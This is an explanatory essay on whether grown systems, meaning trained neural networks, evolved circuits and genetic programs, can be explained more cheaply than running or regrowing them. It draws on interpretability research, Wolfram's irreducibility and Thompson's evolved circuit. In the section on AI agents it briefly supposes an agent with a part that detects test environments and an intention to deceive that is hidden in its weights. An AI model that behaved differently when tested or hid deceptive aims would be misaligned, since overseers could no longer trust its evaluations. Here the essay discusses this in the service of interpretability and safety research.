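# Is There a Shortcut to Reverse-Engineering Trained Networks and Evolved Programs?

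## What would count as a shortcut?

Reverse-engineering means working out how a finished thing works by taking it apart, without its maker's plans. People do it to engines, microchips and software, where they can count on somebody having chosen each part for a reason. Nobody designed the parts of a trained neural network or an evolved computer program. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An evolved program is code that arose through random changes to earlier code. Both are *grown systems*, meaning that an automatic search changed them step by step and kept what scored well.

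A shortcut is a way to learn something with less computation than a more laborious method would take. The laborious method may be a single run lasting a fraction of a second or a training run lasting weeks. Whether anyone can explain a grown system with less computation than running it many times, or growing it again, depends a good deal on what the explanation is for.

### How the two kinds of system grow

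A network starts training with random weights. A computer runs it on a batch of examples, measures how wrong each output was (the loss), averages the losses, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower that average. It then moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction and repeats the process with a new batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent because each batch is a random sample. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that the batch average is only an estimate of the loss over all possible inputs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Their usual run took 250,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024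 tokens, so each final weight was its random starting value plus 250,000 small corrections.

Genetic programming breeds programs instead of adjusting numbers. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the process as a loop. The computer first generates a population of random programs from permitted operations, variables and constants. It runs each program and scores it by how close its behaviour is to an ideal. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents; a common method draws a few programs at random and picks the best. The computer then creates offspring by crossover, which combines randomly chosen parts of two parents, or by mutation, which alters a randomly chosen part of one. The loop repeats until a program is good enough or the loop reaches a set number of generations.

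The programs are usually trees. In max(x+x, x+3\*y), "max" is at the top, the two sums are below it, and the variables and the number 3 are the leaves, so crossover can replace one branch with a branch from another tree. The user does not need to know the form of the solution in advance.

That convenience is also why no design document exists. People choose the permitted operations and scoring rule for a program, or the layout, data and loss for a network, and the search finds the instructions or weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anyone with the file can still read every weight exactly. An evolved program is even easier to read. The example that Poli and colleagues print tests whether x exceeds 15.43 and, if it does, adds 2.3787 to it. A programmer can follow each instruction and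 still have no idea why the threshold is 15.43.

### What reverse-engineering looks for

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour in terms of the computations its internal parts carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: split the network into simpler parts (decomposition), form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses.

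Splitting a network into parts is already hard. Its visible units are neurons, each of which computes a single number, but Barez and colleagues describe how one neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns in the network's internal activity that stand for something and may spread over many neurons. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour.

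A small example comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. One of these networks has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers, one at a time, and its task is to give the position of the second largest. After some rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and on the input. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values. Neuron 4 takes the new input minus that sum, or zero if the difference is negative. The inputs 3, 1 and 5 give these values:

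| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far was negative. This running maximum is a feature, and the two neurons and their connections are a circuit that computes it. A short proof by induction shows that the pattern holds for sequences of any length. It is exact only for idealised weights of 0, +1 and −1, which the trained weights approximate.

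Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By that definition, an explanation's value depends on what it lets people do, and the alternatives to having one vary enormously in the resources they require.

### Four meanings of the word

A shortcut in *prediction* would give the system's output for a particular input without going through the system's own steps. The running maximum is a small example. Finding the sum of neurons 2 and 4 after ten inputs takes only ten comparisons, while running the whole network takes roughly 6,000 arithmetic operations, though the comparisons don't give the network's final answer. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes.

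In many cases, people want to know how often a network is right, or how often it produces something dangerous, rather than its output on a particular input. The ordinary way to estimate such an average is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. A shortcut in *estimation* would give the average with fewer runs. The error from sampling shrinks slowly. In the setting that Wu and colleagues study, a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs. So 10,000 runs bring the typical error down to about a hundredth of the spread of the outputs, and reducing it to a thousandth takes a million.

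The alternative is a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the average from the weights. ARC works through a network with 10 weights that has to pick the smaller of two numbers. Each pair of inputs is a point on a plane, and the right answer changes along the diagonal where the two numbers are equal. The weights show that the network's answer changes along a line very close to that diagonal, because two coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The network is wrong in the region between the two lines, which covers about 1/13,000 of the plane's directions, so this fraction is the estimated error rate. It is very close to the measured rate. The deduction took a handful of operations, whereas sampling to the same precision would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

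Sampling and mechanistic estimation also rest on different reasoning. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, although a crude analysis of its structure had suggested an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, assuming that the hundred inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimate counts those hundred outputs as 1 but leaves the untested ones at 0, because nothing in the analysis connects them with the tested ones. If the network always outputs 1, sampling is right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone explains why the network behaves this way. ARC believes that a short explanation would exist in such a case.

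A shortcut in *description* is an account that is shorter than the system but still determines everything the system does, however long it takes to work that out. The theoretical limit is the system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Estimation does not require a short account. The explanations ARC has in mind could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use them.

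Even if a short description exists, someone has to find it. A shortcut in *discovery* would find it with less computation than it took to train or evolve the system. ARC makes a similar distinction for its own kind of explanation. One version of its central conjecture is only that a suitable explanation exists. Another adds that some procedure, run alongside training, can find the explanation in time at most proportional to the training time.

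Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. Someone can know that a network's error rate is 1 in 13,000 without knowing which pairs of numbers it will get wrong. A training script that generates its own data from a random seed can be a very short description of a large network, but the only obvious way to find a given weight from the script is to repeat the training.

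### What each shortcut has to beat

A rough formula gives the amount of computation needed to run and train a language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token for a forward pass, the run from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

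The formula leaves out some of the computation. Kaplan and colleagues drop the part that grows with the length of the text, which is small as long as the model's internal width exceeds about a twelfth of that length. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recovers 2N as the limit for large models, or for short texts and small vocabularies. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) counts the operations inside the model in more detail and keeps the overall factor of 6. Corrections of this size hardly affect the comparison that follows.

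"Re-running the process" can mean either processing one token with the trained model or repeating its training. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens is near the upper end of what Kaplan and colleagues trained. Processing one token with such a model takes 2 × 10⁹ operations, while training it takes 1.2 × 10²⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁰ times as many. This ratio is three times the number of training tokens, regardless of the number of parameters.

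| Shortcut in | What it would supply | What it has to beat | Size of that baseline for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | One output | One run | 2 × 10⁹ operations for one token |
| Estimation | An average over many inputs | Sampling to the same precision | 2 × 10¹³ operations for 10,000 one-token runs |
| Description | A complete account of the system | The system's own length | 1 billion weights |
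| Discovery | The search for that account | Growing the system | 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations |

Suppose a method of analysis takes 10¹⁵ operations on this model. Using it to predict one token would be wildly inefficient, since a forward pass takes half a million times fewer operations. Using it to estimate an average to the precision in the table would take fifty times as many operations as sampling. But if it produces a complete description of the model, it is extremely efficient, since training took 120,000 times as many operations.

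The baselines also don't always come in the same order. ARC gives a hypothetical case in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. On the example model that comes to 2 × 10²⁷ operations, about 17 million times as many as training took. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using roughly 3 million runs in all. This estimate is valid only if the conditions are independent, which has to be established by analyzing the structure because no feasible number of samples would reveal it.

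Whether analyzing an evolved program counts as a shortcut also depends on the comparison. Genetic programming scores each candidate by running it, so with, say, 1,000 programs, 50 generations and 100 test inputs, evolving one winner takes five million runs. An analysis that takes as much computation as a thousand runs of the winner would use far more than a single prediction but far less than another round of evolution.

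Operation counts also leave out human effort. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic analysis requires researcher time, complex experiments and slower iteration as well as computing, whereas tests of outward behaviour need only forward passes and a comparison with reference answers. The 6,000 operations in a run of the 432-weight network would occupy an ordinary processor for a few microseconds at most, but researchers at ARC put substantial effort into that network and have not fully understood it. The largest network in the collection that they believe they more or less understand has 32 weights.

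## Does computational irreducibility apply to trained networks?

The broadest argument against a shortcut was developed for much simpler systems, before modern neural networks existed. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) starts from the point that anyone can calculate what a physical system will do by simulating every step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist, has spent much of his career studying when a faster method exists.

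A formula can give a planet's position in an idealised orbit at any date, without computing the positions in between. A computationally irreducible system has no such formula. Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that predicting one takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". This is a different problem from chaos. A chaotic system is hard to predict because nobody knows its starting state exactly, whereas an irreducible system would take just as much work to predict for someone who knew its rules and starting state perfectly. Anyone who has a trained network's weights is in that position. If networks are irreducible, that person can run the network but can't predict its output with much less computation than running it takes.

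### Rule 90 and rule 30

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that all update at once, each according to its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black, and white otherwise. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour if it and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise.

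Rule 90 has a shortcut. If black counts as 1 and white as 0, each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours in the previous row, with 2 counted as 0. When the pattern starts from one black cell, a later cell is therefore black if the number of routes down to it from the starting cell is odd, and white if it is even. Each step of a route moves one place left or right. A route that ends x places to the right after t steps must include (t+x)/2 steps to the right, so there are C(t, (t+x)/2) routes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The cell is black exactly when t+x is even and this number is odd.

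We don't need to calculate the number of routes, C(n, k), to tell whether it is odd, because it is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. At step 5, n is 101 in binary. For the cell at x=1, k is 3, or 011, which has a 1 in the middle place where 5 has a 0. The number of routes is therefore even (10), and the cell is white. For x=3, k is 4, or 100, and 5 also has a 1 in the first place. The number of routes is therefore odd (5), and the cell is black. At step one million, this check compares 20 binary digits, while running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

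Nobody has found anything like this for rule 30, although the two rules look about equally simple. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) traces one difference in their behaviour to the "or" in rule 30. If either the cell or its right neighbour is black, the other's colour makes no difference. In rule 90, both neighbours always affect the result, so adding up routes works.

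In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below the starting cell. One asks whether finding the nth cell takes an amount of work at least proportional to n. Running the rule directly takes work proportional to n², so a much faster method could exist even if the answer is yes. The question is still open. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) shows that, given a suitable representation of any fixed diagonal of the pattern, looking up a cell on that diagonal takes work that grows only with the number of digits in n. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, and the construction gives no lower bound on the work a centre cell requires.

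There is some evidence against rule 30 having a shortcut like rule 90's. Rule 90's shortcut compares binary digits, which a machine with a handful of internal states can do by reading them from right to left. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's centre column to show that any machine that generated the column this way would need at least 8,191 states. This excludes small machines of that type, but not other methods.

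Some rules that look complicated have also turned out to have formulas. Under rule 22, a cell turns black if exactly one of the three cells above it was black. Although this isn't a simple sum like rule 90, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves an exact formula for the pattern that grows from one cell. It leaves open whether rule 30, which is less symmetric, allows anything similar. So the irreducibility of rule 30, the best-known example, is a conjecture, supported mainly by decades of failure to find a shortcut. In the caption to a similar example, Wolfram writes only that the behaviour "appears to be computationally irreducible".

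### Wolfram's minimal models of learning

Applying the idea to neural networks requires further argument, because people select networks for doing something useful, whereas rule 30 was not selected for any purpose. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) examines the effects of selection in systems small enough to draw in full, using a cellular automaton in place of the network and random mutation in place of gradient descent.

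One experiment used automata with three colours, whose rules each list 27 outcomes, one for each combination of three neighbouring cells. The goal was a pattern that grew from a single cell and died out after exactly 40 steps. The search started with a blank rule and repeatedly changed one outcome at random, discarding any change that moved the lifetime further from 40. Separate runs reached the goal with patterns that had little in common.

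Wolfram's "rule arrays" are a closer analogue of neural networks. Each cell at each step has its own rule, chosen from two options. These choices correspond to a network's weights, and a mutation switches one of them. By making such mutations, Wolfram found arrays whose patterns lasted exactly 50 steps. In a version built from the logical operations "and" and "exclusive or", one search for a 30-step pattern made 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the final array. He also used 50,000 mutations to train an array to approximate a numerical function, with the position of a black cell in the top row as the input and the position of a black cell in the bottom row as the output.

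Most of the solutions look tangled, and Wolfram could not recognise the role of any part of them. For the 50-step task, he could easily build a tidy solution by hand by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but random mutation normally failed to find it. He also built arrays by hand for functions of three true-or-false inputs, by writing out the formula and laying out its operations in the grid. These arrays were easy to follow but considerably larger than the ones mutation produced.

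He concludes that learning picks out pieces of behaviour that happen to work, from the enormous variety of complicated behaviour that simple programs produce, rather than constructing mechanisms. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of from bricks made to fit. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there. On his account, irreducibility supplies the variety and also makes the effects of mutations random enough that the search rarely gets stuck. He thinks it follows that people can have a system they understand or one that makes full use of computation, but not both.

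The experiments support only part of this. They show that a very crude search can solve small tasks in discrete systems, and that its solutions look disorderly and differ from run to run. They don't show that the solutions are irreducible. Wolfram never compares the computation needed to run an array with the least needed to predict it, and says only that the search uses "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes". That expectation is wrong for the output of some arrays. If an array computes a function of three true-or-false inputs, there are only eight possible cases, so a table of eight entries gives every output without running the array, however tangled it is.

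How tangled the solution is also depends on the search method. When Wolfram started from a uniform array, tried every possible mutation at each step and kept the best one, the search for a given lifetime arrived at a slow but visibly mechanical solution. The same method got stuck when he used it to learn the numerical function. Gradient descent is a different kind of search, and it can produce a mechanism with a short proof, as the running-maximum circuit in ARC's 432-weight network shows. Wolfram may be right that such mechanisms are atypical, but his pictures can't establish this for systems that nobody in these experiments took apart.

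### From ecosystems to AI agents

A related argument from biology reaches the stronger conclusion that an ecosystem is irreducible, so the only way to learn its future state in detail is to let it unfold. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating the time between, but ecologists have no comparable method for a forest or a lake. They can't list in advance which features of the surroundings will matter to a species, the species affect one another in too many ways, and organisms create new niches that did not exist when the forecast was made.

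The argument then extends to large neural networks by analogy. Training, like the long adaptation that produced brains and ecosystems, builds intricate structure from a simple procedure. An advanced AI agent acting in the world would have the same troublesome features as an organism in its habitat. The agent and its environment together would therefore be irreducible, so the most efficient way to predict what the agent does in an environment would be to run it in exactly that environment, and studying its circuits would offer no shortcut. People who accept this argument conclude that safety plans should rely on secure experiments and simple models of behaviour, such as those from game theory, and that detailed study of a network's internals will help little.

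The cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a European programme that started in 2013 and aimed, among other things, to simulate a human brain from individual neurons up. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested within about a year, and a detailed causal model of the brain is still far away. According to the argument, the project failed because brains are irreducible. But critics at the time objected that a large simulation was premature and that the project had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour. Those are ordinary planning failures. The project was also trying to build a working replica, which is far more than someone needs to find out whether a network has a particular dangerous tendency.

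The analogy is also weak because neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of a brain's cells, while researchers can easily read every weight and internal value of a network. They can also rerun the network from exactly the same state, change one part and observe the effect, calculate how any output depends on any weight, and save copies throughout training. Defenders of the argument point out that none of this makes an irreducible process reducible. But it removes many of the obstacles that have slowed neuroscience, so slow progress on brains is poor evidence about networks.

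The weakest step in the argument is the inference from irreducible behaviour to useless internals. A spectator can't predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without doing something close to what the program does. But someone who knew that it searches through possible continuations and assigns high values to winning positions could predict that it will beat an amateur. This is a coarse-grained prediction, one about a summary property rather than the details. Researchers might similarly find a part of an AI agent that checks whether the agent is in a test environment, alter that part's output and see the agent behave quite differently. This second example is optimistic, but the definition of irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

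People are the most difficult case for the argument. Human brains are among its own examples of irreducible systems, yet people often predict one another well from their goals, habits and knowledge. If brains are irreducible, then irreducibility doesn't rule out useful prediction.

Defenders of the argument have conceded that goals and habits are good guides to behaviour and that a coarse-grained model can make reliable predictions about an irreducible system. A famous model of this kind in evolutionary biology predicts the sex ratio of a great many species without details of their genes or habitats. If males become rare, each male has more offspring on average than each female, so parents who produce sons gain an advantage until the numbers are about even. Defenders also accept that interpretability will yield some useful knowledge, though slowly.

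The remaining claim is that goals are easiest to find in behaviour. Biologists learned that animals have a sex drive by watching them, and still know little about which genes produce it. An intention to deceive might likewise be easy to describe in terms of behaviour but scattered through a network's weights. Even a correct account of it, tested in some environments, might fail in one that nobody could test. These worries are reasonable, but they no longer depend on irreducibility. They concern how fast research will go and how far its findings will generalise, which only evidence about research on networks can settle. Running the agent isn't always an acceptable alternative either, because testing whether it will do something catastrophic when it has the chance means giving it that chance.

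A more basic objection is that "irreducible" treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Chemistry and ecology both rely on simplified models, but chemists' models hold up much better in new conditions. Neither field can follow every molecule, so that limit doesn't explain the difference.

### Simple laws inside complicated automata

Cellular automata offer a cleaner test of whether irreducible detail prevents coarse-grained prediction. One of the two rules in Wolfram's first rule arrays was rule 146. He places it in class 3, his category for automata whose behaviour looks random. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the cell itself is white.

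Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells, look only at every third step, and record only whether each block is entirely black. Checking the possible cases shows that three adjacent cells can all turn black only if the five cells above them were all black. Likewise, those five require seven black cells above them, and those seven require nine. So a block is entirely black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were entirely black at the start.

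The coarse description is itself a cellular automaton, rule 128, in which a cell is black only if all three cells above it were. This makes it trivial to predict. We can tell whether a block will be entirely black after 3,000 steps of rule 146 by checking whether 6,003 cells in the starting row are all black, whereas running the rule takes about 9 million updates.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied this kind of simplification systematically in 2004. They found coarse-grained versions of automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including at least one automaton that can perform any computation an ordinary computer can. The details of such an automaton are as hard to predict as the behaviour of any computer program, because a general method for predicting them would also predict every program. Its large-scale behaviour can still follow a simple rule.

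This shows that some facts about a system can be predicted with little computation even when the details can't. But those facts may not be worth knowing. The coarse rule for rule 146 is exact, but with a random starting row it almost always predicts that a given block won't be entirely black. The chance that the block will be entirely black is 1 in 512 after three steps of rule 146 and 1 in 32,768 after six.

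Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let people predict some of its behaviour without simulating every step. He counts the smooth curves that describe a network's training progress among them, but doubts that such regularities will reveal much about how the network processes information. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, by the mathematician Eric Rowland, proves that Rule 30 also has regularities, in the form of nested patterns along the right-hand side of its triangle, but these haven't helped anyone predict the centre column. Whether a network's regularities reveal the facts people care about, such as how often it makes a certain error, is a question that no general theorem about irreducible systems answers.

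### Three claims that people run together

"Neural networks are irreducible" can mean that a forward pass is irreducible, that training is irreducible, or that the finished network has no simpler description. Each could be true without the others.

The claim about the forward pass concerns prediction, and it is hard to state for a single network. Irreducibility is about how the work of predicting a process grows as the process gets longer, but a forward pass through a given network always has the same number of layers. The claim would also matter little if it were true, because running one pass takes little compute. It matters more for an agent that produces a million tokens, each of which depends on earlier tokens and on how the environment responded. If that process is irreducible, nobody can find the millionth token without doing most of the work of producing the others. But the claim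 is about exact outputs, and it might still be possible to estimate an average over many runs with less compute. Hardness proofs can limit that possibility in particular cases.

If training is irreducible, nobody can find the final weights without going through most of the updates. The trained network could still be easy to explain, because a complicated history can have a simple outcome. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour cellular automaton (code number 150898) whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays one colour for at least a million more. Predicting when the column would settle might have required running the automaton, but its behaviour after that can be described by naming the colour.

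Irreducibility concerns how much computation prediction takes, so it has no direct bearing on the claim that the finished network has no simpler description, which is about length. Eight outcomes and a starting cell completely describe Rule 30, yet it is the standard example of a system that nobody can predict with little computation. (Logical depth measures the time needed to compute an object from a short description.) A table of a million random bits almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, but anyone can look up any bit in a single step. A network could likewise be impossible to predict without running it and still have an exact description far shorter than its list of weights, or it could be easy to predict and have no such description.

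## What was found when evolved circuits and programs were taken apart?

Wolfram argued that learning produces tangles rather than mechanisms, but he did not take his evolved automata apart. Other researchers have spent years dissecting evolved systems. The best-known case is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s.

### A tone detector without a clock

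Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuit was confined to a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells computed and where it sent the result.

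The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals tens or hundreds of thousands of times longer.

The search started with 50 random strings. To score each string, the computer loaded it onto the real chip, played two tones in ten half-second bursts in random order, and measured the output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from crossover and an average of 2.7 random bit changes per string.

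None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one in generation 220 mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,100 the output stayed almost perfectly at 5 volts for the slow tone but still followed the fast one up and down. The last visible faults disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, mainly because each of roughly 250,000 tests lasted five seconds.

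Thompson then looked for the parts that mattered. He traced the wiring back from the output and found that only about half the cells had any path to it. He also used a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the score didn't fall. This left 32 cells unfixed. Fixing certain cells individually did so little damage that noise hid it, but fixing all of them together did noticeable damage, so Thompson also had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the occasional spike.

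Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. One of them did not send its own result anywhere, but the circuit worked much worse when Thompson fixed that result at a constant value. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit diagram therefore did not fully describe the circuit, even though it showed every connection.

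The circuit also depended on temperature and on its location on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but outside that range the output began to flicker. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the chip, the circuit that had been the best lost about 7% of its score. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. This took about seven hours of testing, far less time than anyone needed to understand the circuit.

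### What the later analysis explained

In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Layzell (1999) analyzed the circuit again with more tools. They warned that an evolved system might not divide into parts with separate roles, and compared some of their methods to those of neuroscience.

They first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates, although they knew this was not quite right. The resulting diagram had three parts, A, B and C, and several feedback loops. But some gates ignore one input when the other has a certain value. For example, if one input to an OR gate is 1, the gate outputs 1 whatever the other input is. When the circuit's input is high, a chain of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. All the gates in A and B settle at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds, and C holds the output steady.

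The high part of the wave lasts 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The circuit appears to do nothing for almost all of that time, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the high part ending, the output reflects how long it lasted.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and tried to prove it wrong. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside one at a time and saw no activity, though the routing sometimes stopped the circuit from working. A detector they built for very short pulses found none. They also simulated the circuit and built a copy from separate chips, but neither could tell the tones apart.

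The evolutionary record gave a better clue. In the first ancestor that responded to frequency, the output oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its parent's output always oscillated at the slower rate, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutation had changed only details that the diagram left out, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

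In the final circuit, part A briefly oscillates in one of two ways after each pulse, and B and C turn the difference into a steady output. The researchers understood this stage well enough to simulate it. It depends on the exact delays along the wires leaving A. The puzzling cells lie on or next to those wires, so interfering with the cells changes the delays. The researchers still couldn't explain how the length of the pulse affected A's starting state when nothing in A was changing. They guessed that some unknown part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing charge, but couldn't confirm it.

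A five-second test can't show whether a circuit will start to misbehave after a month, but even this partial explanation gave a reason to think it wouldn't. Every high half-wave returns all the logic to the same state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over time. This coarse-grained prediction didn't require knowing how the timing worked, and checking it without the analysis would have meant running the circuit for a month.

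Other evolved circuits were no easier to understand. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve oscillators and found that some of their circuits had instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the circuits that worked legitimately were often impossible to understand when analyzed later.

### Code that does nothing

An evolved program avoids these physical difficulties. It gives the same results on any machine that follows the rules of its language, so its text completely describes its behaviour. But that text can be very long. In genetic programming, *bloat* is growth in program size without a matching improvement in score, and much of the extra code is inactive. In x + (y − y) × B, for instance, B could be a branch of ten thousand instructions, and deleting it would not change the result.

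One explanation for bloat is that inactive code protects a program's offspring. Crossover usually does harm when it alters working code, so a parent with plenty of inactive code is more likely to have offspring that score as well as it did. In *Dynamics of Evolutionary Robustness*, Piszcz and Soule (2006) found that, in programs evolved to fit a curve, this pressure to tolerate changes pushed the population away from better-scoring programs towards worse ones that tolerated changes better.

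Simplification can remove much of this code. One method applies algebraic rules, such as replacing y − y with 0 and 0 × B with 0, but it catches only patterns that somebody has listed. Another runs the program on test cases and looks for branches that always produce the same value. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), by the computer scientist William Langdon, describes large evolved trees that contain such branches. A constant can replace each one without changing the output.

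*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) uses simplification to compare evolved trees with the code that determines their behaviour. The full trees grow quickly after the first generation or two, while the simplified ones are much smaller. The method can also produce shorter, approximate programs by giving up some accuracy, at tolerances from 2.5% to 20%.

This shortcut shortens the program's description and can take very little computation. Running a program already computes the value of every branch, so finding the constant ones requires little more than saving those values. But a branch that is constant on every test might vary on another input, so the shorter program is a faithful explanation only for inputs that somebody has tested or reasoned about.

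### Changes that never reach the output

A branch's value can vary from one input to the next without affecting the program's answer. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured how often this happens. He evolved programs to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. The programs could add, subtract, multiply and look up their own earlier answers, and invalid lookups returned a default value. Each of the ten runs had a population of 50,000 programs and lasted 1,000 generations, with no limit on program size.

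He took one large tree from each run. At every place in the tree, on every test, he replaced the computed value with a random number and checked whether the final answer changed. Of the 9,743,720 replacements, 99.7% had no effect. Adding 1 to the value instead gave almost the same result.

Five of the ten trees got all 20 numbers right. Langdon's percentages imply the following counts for them:

| Places in the tree | Places where adding 1 changes any of the 20 answers |
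|---|---|
| 771 | 58 |
| 23,377 | 32 |
| 35,727 | 26 |
| 51,697 | 29 |
| 53,305 | 17 |

The largest tree has the fewest sensitive places. A person can write a correct 11-element program that looks up the previous answer (default 1) and the one before it (default 0), then adds them. So the amount of code that matters in these trees is much closer to the size of that program than to the size of the trees.

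Langdon attributes this to lost information. Addition turns two numbers into one, so nobody can tell from the result 8 whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. A disturbance deep in a tree has to pass through many operations, any of which may cancel it. In these programs, multiplication by zero often cancelled disturbances, but lookups that returned their default value cancelled many more. The fraction of disturbances that survived d levels fell roughly as e^(−d/3) to e^(−d/5), depending on the tree, so it dropped a hundredfold over 14 to 23 levels.

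Programs can tolerate changes even without selection. Langdon (2022) found in *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* that small changes deep inside randomly generated polynomials, with up to 750,000 additions and multiplications, seldom affected any of 1,501 test cases. Ordinary software tolerates far fewer changes, but still many. Schulte and colleagues made random changes to 22 existing programs, and on average 36.8% of the changes left the tested behaviour intact.

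The loss of information makes one kind of analysis much easier. In most of the Fibonacci trees, nearly all the sensitive places were within eight levels of the output, so someone trying to explain a tree could start there and ignore almost everything else. Langdon used the same property to speed up evolution. When an offspring differed from its parent in one branch, his software recalculated values from that branch upwards and stopped as soon as they matched the parent's. Together with a related method, this reduced the number of operations by a factor of 27 to 41. This is a shortcut for predicting an offspring's output, but it works only because the computer has already run the parent.

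It also makes faults harder to find. An error deep in a program may leave every tested answer correct but affect a later answer on a different input. A part of a program can also be useful even if disturbing it has no effect. For example, two branches might do the same job, so that disturbing either one alone changes nothing.

### A complete family tree

Biologists ran into this problem in an experiment with unusually complete records. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate through copying errors, and compete for processor time. Programs earn extra time by performing logical functions, and the largest reward is for EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match. The only logical operation available is "not and", and EQU needs at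 least five uses of it.

The researchers traced one population's final dominant program back through 344 steps, each with at least one mutation, to an ancestor that could only copy itself. EQU first appeared at step 111. It depended on the mutation at step 110, even though that mutation had destroyed a simpler function and reduced fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program lost that ability. Without the record of the program's ancestors, nobody would have had a reason to single out that mutation.

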